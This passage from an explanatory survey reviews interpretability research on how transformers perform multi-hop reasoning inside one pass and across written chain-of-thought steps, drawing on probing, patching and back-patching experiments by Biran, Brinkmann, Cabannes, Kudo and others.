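To exceed 90% accuracy, the models needed three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops. Each extra hop took one more layer, as the account of ordered lookups predicts. Three data points are too few to firmly rule out slower growth, but activation patching on a 12-layer model also suggested that it looked up each successive person in a deeper layer.

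Yao and colleagues prove a lower bound as well. In their questions, the words for the relations come before the person's name, so the hidden states at those words can't depend on who the person is. They can only pass on a description of the combined relation. For some sets of relations, k hops can combine in at least (3/2)^k different ways, and telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits. The last four tokens of the question receive at most 4LpdH bits through attention, where L is the number of layers, p the bits per number, d the size of a hidden state and H the number of attention heads. This gives

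L ≥ k / (8pdH).

The bound grows linearly with the number of hops, but it is too weak to matter at this scale. For GPT-2 small, with 768 numbers per hidden state, 12 heads and 16 bits per number, the denominator is over a million, so the formula would require a second layer only for more than a million hops. The proof also assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the person in the question. The evidence that real models need one layer per hop therefore comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

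As the number of hops increased, the amount of training data needed grew much faster than the number of layers needed. With 500 people and 20 relations, a 12-layer model learned two-hop questions from 20,000 examples, but three hops took 200,000 and four hops took two million. With one million examples, the model got only 6% of the four-hop questions right. Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 770 million parameters, showed the same kind of growth on a smaller dataset.

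The successful models saw only half of the 40,000 possible two-hop questions, a quarter of the 800,000 three-hop questions and an eighth of the 16 million four-hop questions. They answered the rest by combining facts, not by recalling memorised answers.

Models need most of this training data because there are so many possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, a model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples, even though it still had to make all four hops. The order of training also matters. When they trained a model first on two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, it needed only 100,000 four-hop examples, plus 132,000 shorter questions, instead of two million. Mixing all the questions together from the start helped much less. A 12-layer model clearly has enough layers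 for four recalled hops, but training it only on the hardest questions is inefficient.

Their design makes the ordering problem easier than it is with ordinary knowledge. They divided the people into five groups, and every question starts in the first group and moves up one group per hop. A fact about someone in the second group therefore always comes second, and the model can store it at one suitable layer. In ordinary questions, a fact about a person's spouse may come first in one question and third in another. To answer both, a model would need copies of the fact at different layers or some other way to access it.

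The data requirement may also help explain why the fine-tuned models could not combine two invented facts. They had seen only 450 different two-hop questions, though in many paraphrases, compared with 20,000 for the GPT-2 models. But a lack of examples can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3 combined one invented fact with one natural one without any two-hop examples in its fine-tuning. It must already have been able to look up at least some natural facts from a name it had just recalled.

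## What probes find inside a single pass

A direct answer shows whether a model completed a chain of dependent steps, but not which layers performed them. If each step needs the result of the previous one, the intermediate answers should appear in order at successively deeper layers. This is easiest to check in models small enough for researchers to work out the learned algorithm.

### A model that climbs one edge per layer

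Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer on trees with 16 nodes. The prompt listed the tree's edges and named a goal and the root, and the model had to write the path from the root to the goal. It got the complete path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The model writes the path one node at a time, but at a fork it has to trace the connection to the goal in a single pass before it can choose a branch.

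The model learned to search backwards from the goal. Layer 1 copies each edge's start node to the position of its end node, and copies the goal to the last position of the prompt. Each later layer finds the edge that ends in the node reached so far and copies that edge's start node to the last position. Five layers remain after the first, so the search can go back five edges.

Linear probes confirmed the first stage. A probe's score for identifying a whole edge from the state at its end node rose from 0.11 before layer 1 to 1.00 (perfect) after it. To test the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. If their account is right, the attention head in layer 4 contributes only the node three edges above the goal, so replacing its output with its output from a different tree that has the same node in that place should not hurt performance. Such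 swaps preserved close to 100% of the model's performance on paths of up to five edges.

On longer paths, the model also searches in parallel. Positions that hold nothing useful, such as commas, start climbing from other nodes, and the last position merges these partial paths with its own late in the pass. A probe recovered the partial paths after layer 4 with a score of 0.93. Replacing the states at those positions with states from another tree made no difference on paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but clearly affected the output on longer ones. The last two layers also provide a fallback for when the search fails by favouring children of the current node that have children themselves, a sensible guess when the goal is far away.

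Six layers can therefore fit five sequential steps, plus whatever the parallel searches add. The method suits trees because each node has only one parent. In the puzzle about A and E, by contrast, both D→E and Q→E end in E, so a backward search would have to follow both edges. The analysis also covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root.

Yao and colleagues, who had traced a similar order for recalled facts, also patched the states at the question's words. In four-hop questions, replacing the state at the fourth relation word still changed the answer as late as layer 4. They infer that the last position starts using that word only then, when it reaches that hop in the chain. Replacing just the MLP outputs at the relation words had an effect only in the first layer, so the model was not processing those words further in the meantime.

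### Reasoning trees in attention patterns

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, probed attention instead of hidden states. Their probe uses how strongly the end of the prompt attends to each statement. It first predicts which statements the solution needs, then predicts the height of each of those statements in the tree of reasoning steps. To keep the probe from learning the task itself, they used a very simple classifier that compares each case with the most similar labelled ones. They also ran the probe on an untrained network and rescaled the scores so that 0 matches that network and 100 is perfect.

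Hou and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer GPT-2 to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, for values of k up to 8. The probe scored between 77 and 94 at identifying the k smallest numbers, and between 88 and 98 at identifying which of them was the answer. It could identify the k smallest numbers from the lower layers, but the answer only from about layer 10. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the 10% of attention heads that focused most on numbers of a particular size, but removing 40% of the heads that focused on particular positions had little effect.

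LLaMA 7B showed the same order on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems in plain English. The probe could identify the useful statements from the model's attention by layer 2, and the next reasoning step in the middle layers. These problems had a tree depth of at most one, and a second set, made up of school science questions, had a depth of at most two. The results therefore show that the model selects statements before combining them, but not how many steps it can perform in one pass. When the number of statements rose from 4 to 24, the probe's score for finding the useful ones fell from 45 to 9, while LLaMA's accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%. The model evidently still found most of what it needed, in a way that the averaged attention pattern did not reveal.

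### Where pretrained models find the bridge entity

The algorithm and training data of a large pretrained model weren't designed around one task, so researchers have to look for sub-answers without knowing where they should be. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for them in two-hop questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They excluded questions that a model could still answer with the song or the word "performer" left out, because a correct answer then suggests a shortcut.

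Researchers can read hidden states with a method called Patchscopes. They write a second prompt that lists a few names, each with a short description, and ends with a placeholder. They then replace the placeholder's hidden state with the one under study and let the model continue. If the continuation names John Lennon, for example, they count the state as representing him. Because the model's own layers process the state further, Patchscopes can find entities in early layers where the logit lens finds nothing.

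The table covers questions the models answered correctly. It gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable and, in brackets, how often it became readable at all.

| Model | Layers | Bridge, at end of subject ("Imagine") | Bridge, at last token ("is") | Answer, at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (56%) | 15.3 (41%) | 16.2 (73%) |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (49%) | 18.2 (34%) | 16.9 (71%) |
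| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (46%) | 14.3 (37%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (63%) | 35.2 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (75%) | 11.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (73%) | 12.2 (66%) | 13.5 (77%) |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared at the end of the subject several layers before the answer appeared at the last token. Biran and colleagues conclude that the early layers complete the first hop at the subject, the middle layers carry the result to the last token, and later layers complete the second hop. In one test of the middle stage, they blocked attention from the last token to the subject in seven neighbouring layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. The order was less consistent at the last token itself, where the answer became readable before the bridge entity in three of the six models.

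Models often answered incorrectly even when the bridge was readable. LLaMA 3 8B had a readable bridge at the subject for 46% of both correct and incorrect answers, but the bridge first appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the answer was wrong, compared with 8.9 when it was right. Four of the six models showed a similar delay. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong, so a late bridge can't explain every failure.

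### Running some layers twice

If the second hop fails because it starts too late, more layers should fix it. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching. They saved a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the saved state at the same position in an earlier layer. When the model had answered a question wrongly despite knowing both facts separately, back-patching with at least one pair of layers produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and the position.

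Back-patching gives more direct evidence of a layer budget than a comparison with written reasoning does, because a written chain also changes the text that the model reads. Back-patching lengthens the computation without adding words, facts or weights. In a 32-layer model, a state saved after layer 20 and inserted after layer 8 goes through another 24 layers, so the path from question to answer has 44. Writing "John Lennon" lengthens the path in a similar way. Consistent with this explanation, back-patching at the subject never worked in LLaMA 2 13B when the state was inserted at a high layer, where few layers remain to finish the computation.

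Back-patching may also help by returning the state to layers that store the fact needed for the second hop. Experiments that edit facts in a model's weights suggest that it matters which layer stores a fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that facts edited in early layers worked best as the first hop of a question, and facts edited in late layers worked best as the second. Inserting copies of the fact at several depths, for example at six layers between 5 and 20, raised two-hop accuracy by 15.5 percentage points, nearly doubling it. *Back Attention* (2025) describes a design change that lets lower layers read states from higher ones in a second run. A one-layer transformer with this addition learned faster than an ordinary one-layer transformer, as did a two-layer model.

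The repair rates are generous because a question counted as repaired if back-patching worked for any one of the roughly 500 possible pairs of layers in a 32-layer model. Some of these successes may come from disturbances that happened to help. Biran and colleagues do not offer back-patching as a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which pair will work. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones answer far more two-hop questions directly, so the rates and layer numbers should not be assumed to hold for current systems.

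### Answers that appear before the bridge

Two hops are a weak test of order, because only one sub-answer has to come first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops (they are a different group from the one that studied automata). They kept questions for which the model got both the full question and every single hop right, and recorded the first layer at which each entity became readable. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

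| Hops | First bridge, at end of subject | Final answer, at last token | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | layer 4.6 | layer 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | layer 4.1 | layer 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | layer 5.6 | layer 4.2 | 70% |

The last column includes only questions where both entities became readable at some point, which leaves 116 four-hop questions. On average, the answer to a four-hop question became readable before the result of the first hop. If a result became readable only when the model completed that hop, the model would have finished the fourth hop before the first.

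Liu and colleagues instead propose that the model recalls many facts first and selects among them later. In their account, the MLPs in the early layers retrieve facts associated with the words so far, including facts that belong to later hops. Attention in deeper layers then extracts the fact that answers the question. They compare the early appearance of the answer to an intuition, which can influence the final choice without resulting from a chain of steps. Consistent with this, the answer became much easier to read at the last token in the deeper layers, as one would expect if it had earlier been only one of several candidates.

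The early answer could also come from a shortcut. Liu and colleagues made sure the model knew each fact, but unlike Biran and colleagues, they did not remove questions it could answer with part of the text missing. According to Pan and colleagues, an earlier Patchscopes study found that models skip the bridge entity on questions prone to shortcuts. A shortcut alone doesn't explain the cases in the last column, where the bridge became readable after the answer, but the model could have both guessed the answer from an association and worked through the hops.

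The early answer may also be readable but have little influence on the output. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the subject, saving the resulting states, and inserting them one at a time into a normal run. In Llama 3, disturbing the last few tokens mattered much less than disturbing the subject. In the older GPT-J, early states at the last tokens mattered more than those at the subject, increasingly so with more hops. But GPT-J did not show the same inversion. On four-hop questions, its first bridge appeared at layer 5.4 on average, before the answer at layer 9.5. The early answer was therefore most striking in the model where the last-token states had the least effect. This does not prove that Llama 3 ignores the early answer, because noise in the subject would not disturb a guess based only on the rest of the question.

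Part of the inversion may come from the measurement. Patchscopes can produce random text from very early states, and common names such as countries will sometimes match an entity by accident. These false matches especially affect a statistic based on the first appearance. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question, the gap on four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on how they applied the filter. They also examined only two positions, so they would have missed a bridge that the model worked out at a word in between.

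These readings weaken the assumption behind Biran and colleagues' timeline, that a hop takes place at the first layer where its result can be read. They don't imply that Llama 3 completes four dependent lookups in four layers. Liu and colleagues also reinterpret back-patching, suggesting that placing a late state in an early layer strengthens recall of the answer there. Even so, the model reached the right answer only after some layers had run again, so the evidence for a layer budget does not depend on the bridge entity being resolved late.

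### Longer chains and deeper layers

Another way to look for successive steps is to vary the length of the chain and see whether the answer emerges in later layers when the chain is longer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) does this with short stories that link family members by 2 to 10 relations and end just before the word for the relation in question, such as "grandson". The stories supply the links, so the model only needs to know how relations combine.

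In pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters, the logit lens showed family words from about two-thirds of the way up the layers. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed no difference, but they were also bad at the task. Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence. They contrast it with a 2025 study by Csordás and colleagues, which found no sign that later layers combine sub-results, but that study averaged over all the tokens of each answer.

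When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, the models needed more layers for long stories than for short ones. They did worse on stories of 11 to 15 relations, perhaps because they had no spare layers. Models fine-tuned with only small adjustments to the attention weights solved short and long stories at about the same depth, and they also coped with the longer ones. Patching showed that fine-tuned models combine relations partway through the story, at the names and family words. The layer at which the answer appears at the last token therefore doesn't reflect the work done at earlier token positions.

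An answer that a probe can read inside the model may not reach the output. On stories with ten relations, the logit lens decoded the right answer from the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning up to 50% of the time, but the model's final prediction was right only 10% of the time. The model often predicted a blank to be filled in instead, possibly because it was trained on a different format.

### Counting steps in the puzzle

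The puzzle gives the rules D→E, P→Q, B→C, Q→E, A→B, C→D and R→B, states that A holds, and asks about E. Suppose a probe reads the last position of the six-layer model after every layer. What it finds depends on the method the model has learned:

| After layer | Forward from A | Backward from E | Merging rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B | D, Q | no new letter |
| 3 | C | C, P | no new letter |
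| 4 | D | B | E |
| 5 | E | A, R | "yes" |
| 6 | "yes" | "yes" | "yes" |

All three methods solve the same puzzle with a proof depth of four. A probe for C after layer 3 would succeed for both the forward and the backward search. At that point, the forward search has established that C is true, while the backward search has established only that C would be enough to prove E. If the model merges rules at other positions first, the last position goes straight from A to E, so a probe there would never find B, C or D, even though the model has used all four rules.

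Vompa and Tammet observed this ambiguity in a trained model with eight layers. They rotated each layer's hidden states to line up with those of the final layer, then applied the model's output step to measure its confidence at that layer. When every rule had one condition, confidence settled after about log₂(proof depth) layers in at least three-quarters of the problems. When every rule had three conditions, it did not settle until the layer number matched the proof depth. For a proof depth of four, that means layer 2 in the first case and layer 4 in the second.

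The early convergence suggests that the model merges rules, but merging can't be all it does. In deeper models, the same technique increasingly showed which other statements in the problem were provable. Merging A→B and B→C into A→C does not establish B, so Vompa and Tammet suspect that the model both merges rules and works forward. They also warn against using more powerful probes to settle the question, citing a result that a sufficiently flexible method can match any network to any algorithm, even if the network can't do the task.

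A layer-by-layer probe can thus show that a conclusion is available by a certain layer, but the layer number doesn't give the number of deductions behind it. To show that the model followed the four arrows one by one, a researcher would have to find B, C, D and E in that order and also intervene on them. For example, replacing C with another letter after layer 3 should change the result in layer 4 to whatever follows from that letter. Brinkmann and colleagues could run a test this strong on their tree model because they had a specific hypothesis about what every layer writes.

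## How later tokens pick up written conclusions

After the model in the puzzle writes "C", the next pass still has to find the rule that starts from C and apply it. The simulation theorems show that there are weights that can perform such updates, and researchers have since found circuits that do this in trained models.

### The iteration head

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on tasks that process a list one item at a time. A fixed rule turns the current state and the next item into a new state. The model reads the whole list and an end-of-input marker, then writes the state reached after each item. In one task, the state starts at 0, and the rule is to multiply it by the next item, add 1, and keep the remainder after division by 11.

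Take the list 4, 7, 6, 9, which fills positions 1 to 4, with the marker in position 5. Suppose the model has already written the first two states, 1 and 8, in positions 6 and 7. It works out the third state like this:

1. Attention in layer 1 finds the marker and copies its position, 5, to the last token. That token already carries its own position, 7.
2. The MLP in layer 1 computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, which is the position of the next input.
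3. Attention in layer 2 goes to position 3 and copies the input there, 6.
4. The MLP in layer 2 computes 8 × 6 + 1 = 49, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the model writes "5".

In the next pass, the last token is the 5 in position 8. The same steps give position 4, input 9 and a new state of 2.

Neither head needs to retrieve the previous state, because it is the newest token and so is already available at the last position from the first layer. In this circuit the heads attend to the marker and the input list, whereas Pan and colleagues describe iteration heads as attending to text the model has already written.

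The trained models' attention matched this design and hardly varied with the values in the list. When Cabannes and colleagues blocked all attention links outside it, accuracy stayed perfect. When they blocked the link to the marker or the link to the next input, accuracy fell almost to chance. They also took a model trained to copy its input and retrained only the MLP in layer 2 on parity. It reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 rounds of training, so in this case the attention layers fetched the information and the MLP applied the rule. In other cases, neighbouring weights also helped apply the rule.

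The fetching is the same for every rule, so a model that learns it on one task can reuse it on another. Models needed about 1,000 rounds of training to learn parity from scratch, but fewer than 300 in total if they spent the first 200 on the multiplication task. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that code and mathematics in training data may help large models in a similar way.

Training does not always produce this circuit. Models with small hidden states struggled to subtract positions, and some attended only to every second input after layer 1 had merged neighbouring inputs. Even one-layer models learned to write correct chains for parity. On lists of up to 32 bits, though, models with hidden states of 32 numbers that answered directly did better than those that wrote a chain, apparently because adding up the bits was easier for them than keeping track of positions.

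### Paths through trees in a single layer

The six-layer model that Brinkmann and colleagues studied wrote paths from the root of a tree to a goal, and had to search backwards from the goal within a single pass. A model that writes out the backward search needs far less depth. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that one attention layer without an MLP is enough. (They are a different group from the one that tested two-hop recall.)

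In a tree with the edges R→A, R→B, A→C and A→D, let R be the root and D the goal. Each edge enters the model as one token, with one slot for the parent and one for the child. A single attention head can find the path from the goal to the root. It attends to the edge with D in the child slot, A→D, and the model writes that edge. The head then attends to the edge with A in the child slot, R→A. No node has more than one parent, so only one edge matches at each step.

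Going from the root to the goal is harder, because R has two children and neither edge shows which child leads to D. The model therefore writes the backward path first and labels each step "backward". When it reaches R, a second head switches the label to "forward". The first head now favours edges that the model wrote during the backward stage. The model wrote the edge between R and A but not the one between R and B, so it goes to A and then to D. A path of m edges takes 2m written steps, but the model needs only one layer.

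Yang and colleagues also proved that ordinary training finds these weights, starting from zero, and that the trained model works on new trees. In their experiments, they trained models on trees in which every node above the bottom level has two children, and the error also fell to nearly zero on 1,024 trees whose nodes had between zero and three children.

The set-up is simpler than a real language model. The model receives each edge as a ready-made unit, and the proof about training assumes that the vectors for different nodes do not overlap at all. The model also feeds its output vector straight back in instead of choosing a word first, although training brings that vector closer to the exact code for an edge.

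### Neurons that represent states

Shuffles of five cups are a harder test, because a single pass probably can't track them over long lists. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on the group A5, which consists of the 60 even shuffles. The model reads a list of shuffles and writes the running product after each one.

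Attention and the MLPs divide the work much as they do with the iteration head. Attention copies the next shuffle to the position of the last written product, and the MLPs in the last few layers compute the new product. The final MLP alone accounts for 72% of the increase in the right answer's score.

There are 3,600 ways to combine a previous product with a next shuffle, and 60 of them lead to each new product. For every neuron in the late MLPs, Zhang and colleagues listed the 60 combinations for which it contributed most to the output. For 90% of neurons in the final MLP, at least 12 of the 60 led to the same product, whereas chance would give one. That threshold is lenient, but for 15.5% of the neurons, all 60 led to the same product. Two prompts activated almost the same set of neurons if they led to the same product, and almost entirely different neurons if they didn't. The model therefore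 represents the product itself, regardless of which combination led to it.

Some models were trained on chains with missing products. Just before such a model wrote the next product, a probe at the last position could read that product and the two after it, each in a later layer than the one before. When Zhang and colleagues suppressed the first of these products, the probe could no longer read the second either. So the model was computing products one after another in successive layers, ahead of what it had written.

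The circuit worked poorly on lists longer than those in training. A model trained on lists of up to 20 shuffles scored 99% at length 20, 53% at length 23 and 0% at length 30. Each pass still performs only one update, so a lack of depth can't explain the drop.

### What later tokens can read besides the word

Zhang and colleagues also put errors into the written chain. Errors in earlier products barely affected accuracy, but an error in the most recent one reduced accuracy on the next product to 1.7%. We would expect this if the model applies the next shuffle to the last product in the text.

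By contrast, a model trained on chains with such errors wrote the correct next product 89.6% of the time, even though the latest product in the text was wrong. It must have obtained the correct value of that product from somewhere else.

When a false token replaces a correct result, the model probably recovers the correct one from the position immediately to the left. Suppose the text contains a correct product, S1, and the model computes the next one, S2, at S1's position. If a researcher then puts a false token where S2 should be, the input to later passes changes, but the hidden states at S1's position still contain the work that led to S2. A probe could read the true S2 at the last position until the final MLP replaced it with the next product. When Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to S1's position in the last layer, the probe's accuracy for the correct next product fell from over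 90% to almost zero. The same block made little difference in a model trained without errors.

They conclude that the model retrieves its own earlier result. However, S1 is stored at the same position, so the experiment does not fully rule out that the model rereads S1 and repeats the step. Either way, the model uses more than the last word.

In any transformer, a later token can attend to both a written word's embedding and the hidden states that the layers computed at that position from the word and everything before it. The hidden states may include details that the word does not express, such as other candidates for the next word. A person reading the chain sees only the words, which may be only part of what the model carries forward.

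The hidden states carry additional information but do not add depth, because passing information from one position to the next still uses a layer.

### Changing a written value

If written steps work like stored values, changing one should change everything calculated from it. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested this with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model they fine-tuned on two tasks. One task was multiplying large numbers by the school method, and the other was finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down.

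To multiply 8493 by 7, the model first writes that 3 × 7 gives the digit 1 and a carry of 2. Zhu and colleagues changed the carry to 4, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model used the new carry and got 59471 instead of 59451, just as a program would if someone changed a variable while it was running.

When the model multiplied two four-digit numbers, 74% of 9,999 such changes altered the final answer exactly as predicted. About half of the failures came from shortcuts. In one example, a carry was changed from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1. The model used the 9 in the next digit but still gave the result as 7967, apparently because it had learned to copy any number multiplied by 1. Another 767 failures were mistakes in adding the partial results, which do not show that the model ignored the changed value. The success rate was higher on the grid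 task.

Zhu and colleagues found that the words around the values were unnecessary. They shortened lines such as "3*1=3, digit 3, carry 0" to "3*1 3 0" and trained a model on the result. It did about as well as with full chains, and sometimes better. The short version still contains the numbers being multiplied, so the model can match each result to its calculation.

One token can also hold several values, to a limited extent. When one specially trained vector held both the digit and the carry, accuracy on multiplication hardly changed. On the grid task, each vector held the best sum so far for one cell, and accuracy fell by 9% on four-by-five grids.

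Zhu and colleagues then reduced a five-by-five grid of vectors to three by three by merging neighbouring cells. Getting from one vector to the next could now take three rounds of comparing and adding instead of one. The model still predicted sums of one or two digits well, but accuracy fell almost to zero for larger sums. The researchers conclude that only a limited amount of calculation fits between two tokens. However, larger sums also lie further from the start of the grid, so the test does not separate the effect of a number's size from that of its position. With or without merging, probes could read complete values only from about layer 20 onwards, so the model did not start earlier when it had more to calculate.

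### Several routes to the same word

A model that has not been fine-tuned for one task may draw the same information from several places. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, examined Llama 2 7B as it answered questions about invented categories, with worked examples in the prompt. In one question, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses, and Max is a lempus. The model has to say whether Max is bright. It copies the facts it needs from the question and infers first that Max is a tumpus, then that Max is bright.

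Dutta and colleagues identified the attention heads that put the right word into the last position, then traced where these heads read it from. When the model copied a fact, they read the word from the question. When the model made an inference, some heads read the word from the chain of thought it had just written, while others read it from the question and a few from the worked examples, where the word had a different role.

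All the heads that supplied the answer were in the 16th of Llama's 32 layers or later. The earlier layers mostly moved information between related names, for example from "lempus" to "tumpus". In the iteration head, by comparison, only one layer came before the one that supplied the next word. The heads that mattered most for inference could also do the copying and choose which fact to use next, so the model does not seem to have a separate circuit for each task.

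Dutta and colleagues traced the routes without switching them off one by one, because other heads tend to compensate when one is switched off. Their results therefore do not show how much each route contributes. But they suggest that models often ignore an altered step partly because a head that reads the question can still supply the original word.

### Which steps the answer depends on

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the final answer depends on steps at different points in the chain. They used 100 problems from each of three tasks: closing nested brackets, PrOntoQA (the invented categories that Dutta and colleagues also used) and GSM8K. They altered one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and deleted every later step. They then measured what percentage of its lead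 over the best alternative the correct answer lost. A loss of 100% means the lead was gone, and a negative loss means it grew.

The table gives the average loss, followed by the step at which altering the chain had the largest effect.

| Task | Steps | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 97%, step 6 | 96%, step 5 | 61%, step 6 |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 21%, step 16 | 84%, step 16 | −52%, step 11 |
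| Brackets | 12 | under 4%, step 11 | under 10%, step 11 | 12%, step 9 |

Ye and colleagues call the step with the largest effect the reasoning horizon. They place it 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and conclude that later steps contribute little or even do harm. In their results, however, its position ranges from 63% to 100%. For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, the last step had the largest effect, so there was no later decline.

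Gemma answered 99% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly, yet it became more confident in the right answer when a step in the chain was false. The effect grew from −23% at step 11 to −120% later in the chain. Ye and colleagues infer that Gemma had worked out the answer without the chain, and that the chain then only interfered. The other two models were just as accurate on this task but lost confidence when a step was false, so equally accurate models can depend on their chains to very different degrees.

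Linear probes could predict the current nesting depth, the truth value of the final statement, or the type of arithmetic operation from the hidden states, with accuracies between 71% and 92%. A probe recovered the nesting depth from Gemma's states 82% of the time, although the model got none of the bracket problems right. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that Gemma had the correct information but failed to use it. However, depth alone does not determine whether the next closing bracket should be round, square or curly, so Gemma may have lacked the information it needed.

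Deleting the rest of the chain makes the decline hard to interpret. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a step may have little effect because the steps before it were already enough for the answer. An early alteration also removes more of the chain than a late one, so the measured loss reflects both the false step and the missing steps. The method measures only how much the final answer depends on each step. It cannot show whether later steps depend less on earlier ones, because the model writes no later steps after the change. The multiplication experiment can test this, because the model continued the chain from the altered carry.

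## Whether sub-answers exist before they are written

If a researcher changes a written carry and the model's product changes with it, the model must be using the value in the text. It could still have computed the original value in its hidden states before writing anything. The limit on serial depth doesn't rule this out for short problems, because two additions fit easily into a few dozen layers. A model could finish the whole calculation while reading the question and then write down the values it had already computed.

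### Probing every position

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, tried to find the moment at which each value first appears. They gave nine language models arithmetic problems of several levels of difficulty. A two-step problem has this form:

a = 2 + b, b = 4 + 1; a?

The sub-answer is b = 5 and the answer is a = 7. The model can't evaluate the equation for a on first reading it, because b comes later, but by the end of the second equation it has read all the information needed to find both values. In the chain of thought, it repeats the equation for b, gives the value, and then moves on to a.

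Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every token position and layer. They tested each probe on arithmetic expressions absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising sums. They counted a value as derived only where a probe reached 90% accuracy. Before the chain, the best probes read the sub-answer correctly in about 51% of problems and the answer in 18%. Inside the chain, accuracy rose to between 95% and 100%. The patching results agreed, since changing the states of the input part barely affected the chain. They concluded that the models compute these values while writing the chain. The version published in 2026 is titled *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*.

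The 90% threshold suits the chain better than direct answers. When the model had to answer at once, it was right 78% of the time, while probes read the sub-answer in 69% of problems and the answer in 41%. Both probe figures fall below the threshold, but a probe for the correct answer could hardly reach 90% when the model gets 22% of the problems wrong. The 51% before the chain is also hard to interpret, because the model may have partly formed the sub-answer or the probe may be detecting something related to it.

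### Knowing what to compute

A model can prepare for a chain of thought without calculating any of the values in it. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that measured the reasoning horizon, showed this in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, with the sentences in random order. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small.

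One of the easy problems has six sentences about the studios in two schools and the bags in each studio, and asks how many backpacks Central High has. The written solution works out six quantities in turn, starting with the 17 school daypacks in each dance studio. It ends by multiplying 7 film studios by the 22 backpacks in each, which gives 16 modulo 23. Two of the six sentences are about the other school, Riverview High, and the solution never uses them.

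The trained models solved 99% of problems like those in training and almost never calculated a quantity they didn't need. To avoid unneeded calculations, a model must determine before its first line that the daypacks matter and the studios at Riverview High do not. Probes found this information in the hidden states before the model generated any of the solution. They also found which quantities depend on which, even before the question appeared in the input. The second finding surprised Ye and colleagues because the training solutions never included dependencies that the answer didn't require.

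This does not mean that the model already had the number 16. The answer depends on a quantity if a path connects the two in a graph, like the arrows in the puzzle, and a model can merge such paths in parallel without doing any arithmetic. The finding is therefore compatible with Kudo and colleagues' proposal that the model plans first and works out the values as it writes.

Planning itself requires depth, however. A 16-layer model solved longer problems than a 4-layer model with twice as many parameters, although both wrote out their steps. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the work the model does before and between the written steps. Even a model that writes out its steps has to choose its first line in a single pass. Some of the models' mistakes could be predicted from their hidden states before they wrote anything. The models were trained only on this type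 of problem, and Ye and colleagues do not claim that large general-purpose models plan in the same way.

### Why a probe can mislead in both directions

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) questioned whether probes can determine if sub-answers exist before they are written. The paper starts with a value that needs no computation. For a word problem containing the number 43, the question is whether the hidden state at the last token of the prompt still contains the digit 3.

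To find out, Shalev Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in that one digit. Prompts that are identical except for a single token are called minimal pairs. Any difference between their later states must come from the changed digit. Merin subtracted the average state of the ten copies to remove everything they share, then applied a probe to what was left. On questions outside its training data, the probe identified the digit with an average accuracy of 79% to 88% in three of the four models tested and 92% to 97% in the fourth.

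A standard probe, which gets one prompt at a time, scored between 12% and 27% on the same digits, where guessing would score 10%. More training data helped, but the best standard probe reached only 52% when trained on 45,000 questions. The digit changes the state only slightly, while differences between questions change it far more and along the same directions. A low score, such as the 18% for the answer before the chain, therefore doesn't prove that the value is absent.

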